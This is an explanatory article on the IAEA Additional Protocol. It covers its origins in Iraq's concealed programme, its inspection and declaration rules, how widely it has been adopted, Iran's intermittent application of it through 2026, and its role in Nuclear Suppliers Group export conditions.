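Iraq let IAEA inspectors check its declared nuclear material throughout the 1980s, and they found none missing. During those years it was also trying to make a bomb. Some of that work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre near Baghdad where the inspectors checked material, in other buildings that they had no routine right to enter.

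The Additional Protocol of 1997 grew out of this failure. A state concludes it on top of its comprehensive safeguards agreement.

### What Iraq hid

Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation. A machine sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends their path into a half circle. Uranium-235 is slightly lighter than uranium-238, so it turns more tightly. At equal energy the radius of the turn grows with the square root of the mass, and the two radii therefore differ by:

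√(238/235) − 1 ≈ 0.64 per cent

If the beam curves with a radius of 1.2 metres, the two kinds of atom land about 15 mm apart, far enough for separate collectors to catch them. The United States used this method for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned it, largely because it consumes so much electricity. Few people expected a country to revive it in the 1980s.

Iraq built its first production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and also worked on gas centrifuges. Neither project needed the material that inspectors were counting. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash plan to extract enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb from its inspected reactor fuel. It hoped to finish between inspections, which took place twice a year. The Gulf War stopped the plan, and the IAEA later accounted for the uranium.

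The UN Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave inspectors access to any site in Iraq. In June they photographed trucks hurrying uranium enrichment equipment away from a military base near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Iraq admitted the enrichment work in July. But the Council had imposed these inspection powers on a defeated country, and no ordinary safeguards agreement included similar powers.

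### Old powers and new ones

In August 1991 the Director General reported to the IAEA's Board that Iraq was in non-compliance, and a review of the whole safeguards system followed. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes five years in which the IAEA dropped some proposals and refined others. For each proposal, lawyers had to decide whether existing agreements already allowed it.

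Several improvements needed no new treaty. Inspectors could wipe surfaces for traces of uranium wherever they already had access, and analysts in Vienna could study satellite images. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed the Agency's right to make special inspections, a right it tried to use in North Korea a year later. The Board also asked states to send design information as soon as they decided to build a nuclear plant. The standard arrangements had previously let them wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

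The IAEA had no clear right to demand information about work that involved no nuclear material, or to send inspectors routinely into buildings away from the agreed strategic points, so it needed each state's consent for these measures. The staff had named their reform project "Programme 93+2" because they expected to finish within two years of 1993. They sent the Board a draft protocol on 6 May 1996, having already dropped the idea that the IAEA would verify certain imports.

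The Board then set up a negotiating committee, Committee 24, which met from July 1996 to April 1997. Its main disputes, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, included how much notice inspectors should give, how to protect secrets and which states the protocol should cover. National constitutions were another difficulty, because a government whose courts protect private property from searches may be unable to promise that foreign inspectors can enter a company's workshop. The committee therefore softened the duty for some places. If the state cannot provide access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA in another way.

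The Board approved the model text, INFCIRC/540, on 15 May 1997. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements must accept all of its measures or none. The five nuclear-weapon states may choose which measures to accept.

### What a state declares

Article 1 of the model gives the Protocol priority if it conflicts with the older agreement. Article 2 lists the information a state has to supply. If Norland, the invented country used earlier, brings a Protocol into force, it must declare:

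- research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from processing uranium to dealing with used fuel) that the government funds or controls, even if the research uses no nuclear material
- every building on each nuclear site and what it is for, with a map
- factories that make or assemble certain specialised items, such as centrifuge parts
- uranium mines and ore-processing plants
- stocks of raw uranium above ten tonnes
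- exports of specialised nuclear equipment
- plans for its fuel cycle over the next ten years

Private research is harder for a government to track. Norland must make every reasonable effort to report any that concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the treatment of waste that contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

Article 3 sets the deadlines. If Norland's Protocol enters into force on 1 September 2028, along with its safeguards agreement, the dates are:

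| Declaration | Rule | Date for Norland |
|---|---|---|
| First report on equipment exports | 60 days after the end of each quarter | 29 November 2028 |
| First full declaration | 180 days after entry into force | 28 February 2029 |
| First annual update | 15 May each year | 15 May 2029 |

Norland's initial report on its nuclear material is due on 30 October 2028, four months before the full declaration. The extra time for the declaration is reasonable because a government usually knows where its reactors are but may need new laws before it can require a machine-tool company to report what it makes.

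### Where inspectors may go

Visits under the Protocol are called complementary access. Article 4 bars the IAEA from checking the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors do not visit every declared laboratory. Their rights depend on the kind of place they are visiting.

IAEA inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site without first finding anything suspicious. The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already on the site for an inspection, it needs to give only two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. If this rule had applied at Tuwaitha, an inspector who had come to count reactor fuel could have asked to see the building next door that afternoon. Inspectors can also make selective visits to mines and stocks of raw uranium, at 24 hours' notice.

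The IAEA can visit a declared factory or laboratory elsewhere only to resolve a question, such as a mismatch between the state's declaration and an exporter's records. It must first give the state a chance to explain, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

The IAEA can also send inspectors to a location that the state never declared. Suppose satellite images show a heavy power line running to a warehouse in Norland. Norland says the warehouse stores farm machinery, which does not explain the power line. If the IAEA gives written notice at ten on Monday morning, its inspectors can arrive at ten on Tuesday. At first they may only take environmental samples. If the results do not resolve the question, they may return to look around and use radiation detectors. The IAEA has 60 days to tell Norland what its inspectors did, and it must share its findings within 30 days of establishing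 them.

Norland may reply that it cannot open the warehouse. It must then try to satisfy the IAEA without delay, for example by letting inspectors take samples next door. If it simply refuses, the matter goes to the Board, which has the same powers as under the 1971 agreement.

### Samples and secrets

Inspectors take most environmental samples by wiping surfaces with a cotton cloth. Nuclear work sheds tiny particles that are very hard to remove completely. A round grain of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. About 90 million of these are uranium-235 if the uranium is natural, compared with about 2.6 billion if it is enriched to 20 per cent. A laboratory can measure the difference, so one grain may reveal that a plant declared as enriching to 5 per cent has handled more highly enriched uranium.

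Inspectors cannot tell from a particle how much material was present or who made the material. Second-hand equipment can carry particles from its previous owner, and an innocent explanation may take years to check. Inspectors therefore treat a surprising result as a reason to ask more questions.

The IAEA would also like to sample air, water or soil across a large region, which might reveal a plant whose location it does not know. Article 9 bars this until the Board has approved the technique and its procedures, and the IAEA has consulted the state.

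Article 7 lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety and security rules, or keep weapons-relevant knowledge from spreading. Managed access works much as it does under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Norland could, for instance, choose the inspectors' route through a centrifuge hall. But the restrictions must still let inspectors provide credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there.

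The two agreements compare as follows:

| | 1971 comprehensive agreement | 1997 Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of reports | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | Also research, mines, equipment makers, exports and plans |
| First report | 30 days after the end of the month of entry into force | 180 days after entry into force |
| Usual access | Strategic points at declared plants | Any place on a nuclear site, and mines |
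| Usual notice | A week or 24 hours, with some unannounced visits | 24 hours, or two hours during an inspection |
| Undeclared locations | Special inspection, if the state agrees or the Board demands it | Environmental sampling to resolve a question |
| New inspectors | Each needs the state's acceptance | Accepted unless the state objects within three months |
| Changes | Both sides must consent to an amendment | The Board can update the equipment and activity lists, with effect after four months |

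As centrifuge designs change, the IAEA can update the lists without asking more than a hundred governments to accept each revision. It cannot use this power to create new rights of access.

A Protocol takes effect either on signature or when the state notifies the IAEA that it has completed its own legal procedures. Article 17 lets a state apply it provisionally before then, as Iran did for a time after signing in 2003.

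The Protocol might well have exposed part of Iraq's programme. Iraq carried out early enrichment experiments at Tuwaitha, where the Protocol would have allowed inspectors to visit any building and take samples. Tarmiya was not on an inspected site, so the IAEA would have needed a reason to ask about it, and it was unlikely to find one while governments did not share their intelligence.

### The broader conclusion

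For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA usually concludes each year that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has an Additional Protocol in force, the Agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

To reach the broader conclusion, the staff compare the state's declarations with inspection results, samples, trade records, satellite images and published research. They must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. The evaluation can take a long time. Morocco's Protocol entered into force in 2011, and the country received its first broader conclusion for 2024.

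IAEA staff also work out how a state might obtain material for a bomb, using a method described in the agency's 2025 report to the General Conference. They list each plausible route, including those through a secret plant, and estimate how long the state would need to complete it. Routes of up to two years count as near term, those of two to five years as medium term and anything longer as long term. Staff give the most attention to short routes and to those that involve plutonium, highly enriched uranium or the plants that make them. For the secret steps, the IAEA relies on complementary access and on analysis in Vienna.

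By June 2025 the IAEA had used the latest version of this method in 45 states with a broader conclusion. The average number of visits a year stayed the same or fell in nearly all of them. The IAEA argues the method lets it treat states differently "without discrimination" because it applies one procedure to all of them. Some governments, notably Russia's, had earlier worried that judging whole countries would give the staff too much room for political opinion.

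A state with a broader conclusion can receive fewer routine inspections, under an arrangement called integrated safeguards. Used reactor fuel shows why. It contains plutonium, so the IAEA normally aims to detect its removal within three months. But a state cannot use that plutonium without a reprocessing plant. If the IAEA has found no sign of a secret one, it can allow itself a year. The United Arab Emirates has this arrangement and received its fourth consecutive broader conclusion for 2025, according to Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*

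Under the Protocol, states therefore get something in return for the extra paperwork, though they may wait a decade for it. The IAEA also has to renew its broader conclusion every year, and a state can lose it through no fault of its own. According to the European Union, the IAEA could not draw that conclusion for Ukraine for 2025 because the war kept inspectors from verifying some declared material.

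The finding is still a judgement based on the IAEA having seen no sign of undeclared activity. A small, careful programme that had bought nothing suspicious and released no particles near an inspector could go undetected. How reassuring the finding is depends on how hard the IAEA looked, which outsiders cannot easily tell because the detailed evaluations are confidential.

### Who has accepted it

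The number of states with a Protocol in force grew quickly at first. The figures for 2005 and 2010 come from the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Strengthening the International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards* (2025), a working paper by 47 states and the European Union:

| Date | States with a Protocol in force |
|---|---|
| May 2005 | 66 |
| June 2010 | 101 |
| 30 June 2025 | 144 |

The rate was seven new states a year in the first period and fewer than three a year in the second. Guinea and Somalia brought Protocols into force in 2026, raising the total to at least 146.

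In mid-2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force. Of these, 138 had comprehensive safeguards agreements. The other six were the five nuclear-weapon states and India, whose Protocols are narrower. Another 47 states had a safeguards agreement but no Protocol in force.

The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2024. It was still evaluating 61 others that had both agreements, and for 31 states without a Protocol it could vouch only for declared material. The total for 2025 was again 75, with 63 evaluations unfinished, so nearly half of the states that accepted the Protocol in full still lack its main benefit, the broader conclusion.

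Most of the states without an Additional Protocol in force have little or no nuclear industry, but there are important exceptions. As of mid-2025, Argentina and Brazil, which both have enrichment technology, had not signed. Nor had Saudi Arabia, Syria, Venezuela or Egypt, which is building a large nuclear power station at El Dabaa. Algeria, Belarus and Iran had signed but not brought their Protocols into force. Belarus signed in 2005 and now runs two power reactors.

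Staying outside the Additional Protocol is not good evidence of a secret programme, because governments have many other reasons to stay out. Some lack the laws needed to collect information from companies, some dislike the cost, and some object on principle.

### Does membership now require it?

In an NPT Preparatory Committee paper, 47 states call the comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol together "the current verification standard under article III" of the treaty. They argue that the treaty requires safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use, so the IAEA must check that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. The comprehensive agreement gives it good tools for declared material but much weaker ones for anything else. The states conclude that only the two agreements together can fully achieve Article III's objectives. The signatories include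 the United States, Britain and France, but not Russia or China. Iraq, which brought its own Protocol into force in 2012, also signed.

The opponents do not dispute that the Protocol helps inspectors. Brazil's 2008 national defence strategy ruled out accepting further NPT restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Egypt has long objected to taking on more duties while Israel remains outside the treaty. Many non-aligned states insist on distinguishing legal obligations from voluntary measures, and do not want governments to turn voluntary measures into obligations through repetition.

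The treaty's text supports the opponents on the legal question. Article III obliges a state to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA, and a state with a comprehensive agreement in force has done that. The IAEA would hardly have needed to ask each state to consent to the new measures if Article III already required them.

Article III also refers to "the Agency's safeguards system", which, as supporters can point out, need not mean the system as it stood in 1968. The system can develop, as it did when the IAEA raised its standards for the small quantities protocols it will conclude, but a state's duties do not automatically grow with it. The Protocol also goes well beyond the treaty's wording in places, because Article III applies safeguards to nuclear material, while a Protocol declaration covers research and factories that involve no nuclear material.

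The Protocol's supporters also imply that it is not obligatory. In the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), eleven mostly Western states urge members without a comprehensive agreement to "fulfil their obligations". In the next recommendation, they ask the review conference to affirm a comprehensive agreement together with a Protocol as the current standard. They urge states without a Protocol to conclude one, but do not describe those states as being in breach. They also want exporters to require the Protocol before new supply deals, which would be less necessary if every member already had to have one.

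The record of the review conferences is similar. The 1995 conference, which extended the treaty indefinitely, agreed that the IAEA should become better able to detect undeclared activities. The 2010 conference encouraged but did not require states to bring Protocols into force as soon as possible and to apply them provisionally until then. No conference since has agreed on a final document. Supporters of the standard took their paper to the 2026 conference, but the deadlock there was chiefly over Iran, so it is little evidence of how much support the phrase would have had. Under the general law of treaties, later practice can settle what a text means if it shows that the parties agree, and on this question they plainly do not.

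It is fair to call the Protocol a "standard" for good verification, because the IAEA will not draw its strongest conclusion about a state that has not accepted it. But the law does not yet require members to accept it.

The link to disarmament is weaker as a legal argument than as a political one. Article VI commits every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the treaty does not make inspections depend on the results, so a state could not withhold its comprehensive agreement for lack of progress. The Protocol is optional, though, so a government may ask for something in return, and the complaint about unequal treatment has some force when the five can choose which measures to accept. But refusing the Protocol puts little pressure on the countries with the weapons. It mainly deprives the refusing state's neighbours of assurance. In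 Brazil's case that neighbour is Argentina, which has also not joined the Protocol and relies on an inspection agency the two countries run jointly.

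## Iran: applying the Additional Protocol without ratifying it

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 but has never ratified it. It has still applied the Protocol for about seven of the nearly twenty-three years since then, in two separate periods. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives the dates:

| Period | Iran's treatment of the Protocol | Political background |
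|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2003 to February 2006 | Applied voluntarily | Talks with Britain, France and Germany |
| February 2006 to January 2016 | Not applied | UN sanctions, then talks on a nuclear deal |
| 16 January 2016 to 23 February 2021 | Applied provisionally | The 2015 nuclear deal |
| Since 23 February 2021 | Not applied | US sanctions, then war |

The IAEA describes the first period inconsistently. It uses the word "voluntarily" in that report, but in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) it writes that Iran "provisionally implemented" the Protocol from 2003 to 2006. Provisional application under Article 17 of the Protocol binds a state while it lasts, whereas voluntary application is only a policy. Under the general law of treaties, a state can normally end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to join. The 2025 report cites Article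 17 only for the second period.

Iran's 1974 comprehensive safeguards agreement remains in force as long as Iran belongs to the NPT, whatever Iran does about the Additional Protocol.

### From 2003 to 2006

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors then discovered that Iran had hidden nuclear work from them for many years. In October 2003 Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, sign the Additional Protocol and follow it until ratification.

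Iran sent its first Protocol declarations in May 2004. The following month, inspectors took soil and plant samples at Lavizan-Shian, a site in Tehran where Iran had demolished the buildings and carted away earth. They found no nuclear material, but the demolition had left little chance of finding any. In 2005 Iran also let inspectors into some buildings at Parchin, a military complex. The IAEA had requested those visits as a gesture of openness, without claiming a right to them.

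Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2006, when the IAEA's Board reported it to the UN Security Council. Its parliament had passed a law the previous November requiring the government to stop if this happened. Inspectors went on counting uranium at Natanz under the comprehensive agreement, but Iran no longer had to tell them about its research, equipment factories or future plans. In September 2009 it disclosed a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, which by its own account it had been building since 2007. The ten-year plan that the Protocol requires should have included Fordow, though a government that wanted to hide the plant might have left it out.

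### Under the nuclear deal

In the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers, Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. It began applying the Protocol provisionally on the day the relief took effect. The deal did not call on Iran's government to seek ratification until October 2023, when the US administration was to ask Congress to repeal US sanctions laws, so each side would have made its concession permanent at about the same time.

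The deal also gave the IAEA some monitoring rights that go beyond the Protocol. Inspectors were now working under three arrangements at once:

| | Comprehensive agreement | Additional Protocol | 2015 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in Iran | In force since 1974 | Signed, never in force | Political commitment |
| Example | Counting uranium at Natanz and Fordow | Taking samples at undeclared sites | Cameras in centrifuge workshops |
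| After February 2021 | Continued | Stopped | Stopped in stages |

The most important visits under the Protocol came late in this period. In February 2019 inspectors took samples at a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran. In January 2020 they asked to visit two more undeclared sites, near Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused for seven months before letting them in. Laboratories found man-made uranium particles in samples from all three sites. Under the comprehensive agreement alone, the IAEA would have had to request a special inspection, as it did in North Korea in 1993, and Iran could have resisted the request for years.

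Iran never explained the particles to the IAEA's satisfaction. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, Iran has failed since 2019 to give "technically credible answers" about where the uranium came from and where it is now. Western officials suspect that the uranium is left over from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003.

The comprehensive agreement also covers undeclared material, so Iran's silence could breach a treaty in force. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with that agreement for failing to cooperate over "undeclared nuclear material and activities at multiple undeclared locations". Iran had stopped applying the Protocol more than four years earlier, but inspectors had collected much of the evidence under it.

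### What stopped in February 2021

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. In December 2020, days after the killing of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law that gave the other parties about two months to ease oil and banking sanctions. They did not, and on 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring.

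Since then, according to the IAEA, Iran has sent no updated Protocol declarations and inspectors have made no complementary access visits. They have also had no access to the workshops that make, assemble and test centrifuges. Iran at first left the deal's cameras running but kept the recordings. In September 2021 it agreed to let inspectors service the cameras. According to The Jerusalem Post, IAEA head Rafael Grossi complained two months later that Iran had broken the agreement at Karaj, where it made centrifuge parts. In June 2022, after a critical Board resolution, Iran removed 27 cameras.

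As a result, the IAEA cannot tell how many centrifuges Iran has. Until June 2025, inspectors could still count the machines installed at declared plants, but they could not rule out that Iran had made others and stored them elsewhere. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a small hidden plant would be enough to do the rest.

The comprehensive agreement continued to work at the enrichment plants. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the attacks of June 2025 began, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The deal had limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent. At 60 per cent, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235:

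440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg, and 265 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* likewise gives ten weapons by the IAEA's yardstick, if Iran enriched the uranium further.

On the same day in February 2021, Iran stopped following the rule on early design information about new plants, which it had accepted in 2003 as part of its subsidiary arrangements. The IAEA calls this a violation of the safeguards agreement, because neither side can change those arrangements alone. It describes Iran's failure to apply the Protocol as contrary to Security Council and Board resolutions, but not as a violation of the agreement. On this point, the resolutions only "call upon" Iran to apply and ratify the Protocol.

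The loss of early design information soon had practical consequences. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged an immediate visit. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the IAEA cancelled the visit. It still does not know exactly where the plant is.

### The attacks and the loss of access

Israel's attacks lasted from 13 to 24 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Grossi replied that nothing in the safeguards agreement allowed Iran to suspend it.

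The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that 13 of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities escaped damage in 2025. By late February 2026, inspectors had returned to 12 of these at least once, and the thirteenth was under construction and held no nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors into any of the nine damaged facilities, which included all four enrichment plants, and had sent no report on the nuclear material there.

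A tunnel complex at Isfahan had held some of the highly enriched uranium, and satellite images showed vehicles moving regularly around its entrance. Inspectors could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying. The IAEA normally aims to detect the removal of a bomb's worth of such uranium within a month, but it had not checked the uranium for eight months.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. According to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), Iran repeated that it would not develop nuclear weapons, and the two governments agreed that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site, under IAEA supervision. They gave themselves 60 days to negotiate the details. The memorandum does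 not mention the Protocol or set a date for inspectors to return. By early September the United States and Iran were attacking each other again. The Associated Press (2026) reported that American forces had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and that Iran had struck American targets in Jordan.

The Board had put off reporting Iran to the Security Council since its finding of June 2025. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to make the report, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The four sponsors argued in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the IAEA's Statute required the report and that more than a year of patience had brought no improvement.

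Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr power station from 12 to 15 September, but in November the damaged sites were still closed to them. Grossi told the Board that Bushehr was the only place inspectors had inspected in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Iran's deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met.

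Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible while it is under threat of attack. Its ambassador told the Board that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring "would amount to reversing cause and effect", according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster Press TV. He has a point about the cause, since inspectors were working at the enrichment plants until the day Israel attacked. The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and in November it proposed a gradual return. But it holds that Iran cannot make its duties depend on the removal of threats. The danger of attack is also a weak reason for withholding a written report on what happened to the uranium, although Iran may fear that its enemies would use the report to choose targets.

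### A bargaining chip or a broken bargain?

The dates support the view that an unratified Protocol is a bargaining chip. Iran began applying it when other governments offered something in return, and stopped when they increased the pressure or failed to ease it. Both times it stopped, parliament had already passed a law requiring it to do so. Iran stopped in February 2021, less than five weeks after President Biden took office, even though he had said he wanted to return to the deal. It risked little by stopping, because the IAEA could not call this a breach of the safeguards agreement. Iran's bargaining position also improves with time, since other governments will offer more for the inspectors' return as the gap in their knowledge grows.

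Others blame the American exit. The deal exchanged inspections and limits for sanctions relief, and Washington stopped providing the relief while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran went on applying the Protocol for another two years and nine months without the relief it had bargained for, and the visits to Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan all took place in that time. When Iran stopped, the date for seeking ratification was still more than two years away. The Arms Control Association leans towards this reading in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*. It links Iran's gains in enrichment knowledge to the period since President Trump left the deal, and it wants negotiators to bring the Protocol back.

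Iran's continued application of the Protocol after 2018 is good evidence against the crudest version of the first view, but it may only show that Iran hoped for European trade or a new American president. The two readings are compatible. The exchange failed first, and Iran could then end the inspections because the Protocol had never entered into force.

Ratification might have made that harder. The Protocol has no exit clause, so Iran would probably have had to leave the NPT to end it lawfully. In February 2021 Iran kept inspectors at the enrichment plants, where a treaty in force gave them the right to be, and withdrew the access it could call voluntary, which suggests that legal obligation matters. But Iran also stopped following the early design rule, which the IAEA considers binding. After June 2025, even the 1974 safeguards agreement did not get inspectors into the damaged sites. Iran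 might therefore have kept applying a ratified Protocol through the sanctions dispute, but it is very unlikely to have done so after the bombing.

Given its parliament's record, Iran might also have refused to ratify at all, and then the alternative to provisional application would have been no Protocol. Compared with that, seven years of wider access were worth having, above all for the samples from the three undeclared sites. The loss of access to centrifuge workshops is harder to make up for, because even if Iran returned to the Protocol tomorrow, inspectors would have to reconstruct more than five years of centrifuge production, largely from Iran's own records.

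## The Additional Protocol as a condition of nuclear trade

Russia built Iran's power station at Bushehr and supplied its fuel, although Iran never brought an Additional Protocol into force. The NPT allowed the sale because safeguards covered the reactor. The main nuclear exporters' joint rules required only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which Iran had. Since 2004 the United States and some other governments have tried to add the Protocol as a condition of supply. The exporters have agreed to this only for enrichment and reprocessing, the technologies that can produce material for a bomb.

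### Comprehensive safeguards before a sale

The exporters coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments include the United States, Russia and China. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) reproduces the group's account of its history. Seven governments began meeting in London in 1975, the year after India's first nuclear explosion showed that a country could misuse technology it had imported for peaceful purposes. In 1978 the group published guidelines with a "trigger list" of materials and equipment, such as fuel and reactors, that members would export only under safeguards. The safeguards had to cover only the supplied items and what the buyer made with them, as under Article III of the NPT.

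In 1990 a committee of the NPT review conference recommended that exporters set stricter safeguards conditions. Two years later, in Warsaw, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to require safeguards on all of a non-nuclear-weapon state's nuclear activities before any significant new export. The group's guidelines, as given in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), are stricter than the treaty about timing, since members should transfer trigger-list items only once the buyer "has brought into force" a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

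Under the treaty alone, an exporter could ship reactor fuel to Norland, the invented country that joins the NPT in March 2027, as soon as a limited agreement with the IAEA covered that fuel. Under the 1992 rule, Norland has to wait until its comprehensive agreement enters into force, possibly in September 2028. Any delay in completing that agreement also delays its reactor.

The rule has exceptions. Members may still supply what an existing plant needs to run safely, and they may complete contracts they signed before the rule applied to them. China joined the group on 10 June 2004, having signed a deal on 4 May to supply a reactor to Pakistan, which keeps part of its nuclear programme closed to inspectors. In 2008 the group also exempted India, which had never accepted comprehensive safeguards.

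The 1995 NPT conference endorsed the 1992 rule, so importing countries approved the rule as well as exporters. The two groups have never both approved making the Additional Protocol a condition of trade.

### The American proposal of 2004

In early 2004 the world learned that A. Q. Khan, the former head of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, had run a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran and North Korea. On 11 February President George W. Bush proposed that, from the following year, only countries that had signed an Additional Protocol should be able to import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes (PBS, 2004). In *The President's Radio Address*, Bush (2004) also urged exporters to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have working plants.

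The first condition would have been rather weak because it required only a signed Protocol. Iran would have passed, having signed its Protocol two months earlier. If the condition had required a Protocol *in force*, about two-thirds of the treaty's members would have failed, although most of them were not buying reactors.

The group discussed both proposals at Göteborg in Sweden in May 2004. It decides by consensus, so any of its 40 members could block them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Pass on U.S. Proposals*, Argentina and Brazil, neither of which had a Protocol, had reservations about making one a condition of all nuclear imports. Russia wanted to confine the condition to enrichment and reprocessing. Bush's other proposal met even more resistance, because it would have divided countries permanently into those that had the technology and those that could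 not buy it. Some members did not want that dispute a year before the next NPT review conference.

Most of the group's members are major importers of nuclear goods, so Argentina and Brazil were being asked to approve a condition they did not meet. American diplomats kept pressing for the condition that summer. According to a leaked cable from August 2004, which Scoop's *Cablegate* reproduces in part, a Brazilian foreign ministry official told them that Brazil had no "conceptual" problem with the Protocol and "would get there eventually". But Brazil's congress wanted the nuclear-weapon states to make an effort to disarm first. The official thought a British and Austrian text on the condition was already "dead", and he did not want the group to become a "cheerleader" for the Protocol. The American embassy suspected that Brazil also resented being classed with North Korea and Iran.

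### The 2011 rule for enrichment and reprocessing

The group reached a narrower agreement in June 2011 at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, after seven years of debate. Under its earlier guidelines, members were only expected to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The new paragraph 6 requires a buyer, before a sale, to belong to the NPT and comply with it, have no serious safeguards breach outstanding, control its own exports, and promise the seller permanent safeguards and adequate physical security.

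Paragraph 6(c) adds the condition on inspections. The buyer must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. It must also have an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", be carrying out appropriate safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional accounting and control arrangement that the IAEA's Board has approved.

Argentina and Brazil needed this alternative because, without it, they would have had to vote for a rule that barred them from buying. They inspect each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency called ABACC, which works alongside the IAEA. Euratom's members had already accepted Additional Protocols, so they did not need the alternative.

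The wording led to a dispute over whether the NSG considered ABACC as good as a Protocol. Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, argue that the group did not. Goorevich chaired the NSG's Consultative Group, so this is partly an insider's defence, but the article openly acknowledges ABACC's limits. Neither Argentina nor Brazil has a Protocol, so the IAEA cannot draw its broader conclusion about them. According to the article, the exporters accepted the arrangement because both countries already had the technology and their joint inspections had raised no problems. A region without that record might not get the same treatment.

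Jonas and colleagues read "pending this" as expressing hope that both countries would eventually conclude Protocols. But the paragraph sets no deadline, so a state can rely on the temporary alternative indefinitely. Neither country had signed a Protocol by mid-2025.

Paragraph 7 is meant to limit what an enrichment customer learns and makes. Under it, sellers should seek a legally binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium above 20 per cent. For established enrichment methods, they should also avoid handing over design and manufacturing knowledge, and supply the equipment in a form that the buyer cannot copy. Specialists call such a plant a "black box". A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2011) called the whole package a "patchwork compromise" between governments that most feared the spread of the technology and others that also feared discrimination by the few countries that dominate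 the business.

The exporters gave up little by agreeing to it, because they seldom sell this technology. The United States has never transferred it to a non-nuclear-weapon state, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). Reactors and fuel make up far more of the trade, and for those the group still asks for only a comprehensive agreement.

The guidelines are not legally binding, which is why they say "should" throughout. The group has no secretariat and does not vote on export licences. Its members agree to put the guidelines into their national laws, and each decides for itself whether to approve a sale. If one ignores a condition, the others can complain and ask for consultations, but they cannot stop the shipment.

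### Australian and American rules

The guidelines let each exporter add its own conditions. Since 2005, Australia, a large uranium producer with no nuclear power stations, has required non-nuclear-weapon states that want its uranium to have an Additional Protocol as well as a comprehensive safeguards agreement. They also need a treaty with Australia that gives it a say over reprocessing, high enrichment and resale. The Protocol requirement put few sales at risk, because Australia's main customers outside the United States were in Japan, South Korea and the European Union, where Protocols were already in force. For the same reason, it probably persuaded few governments to accept one.

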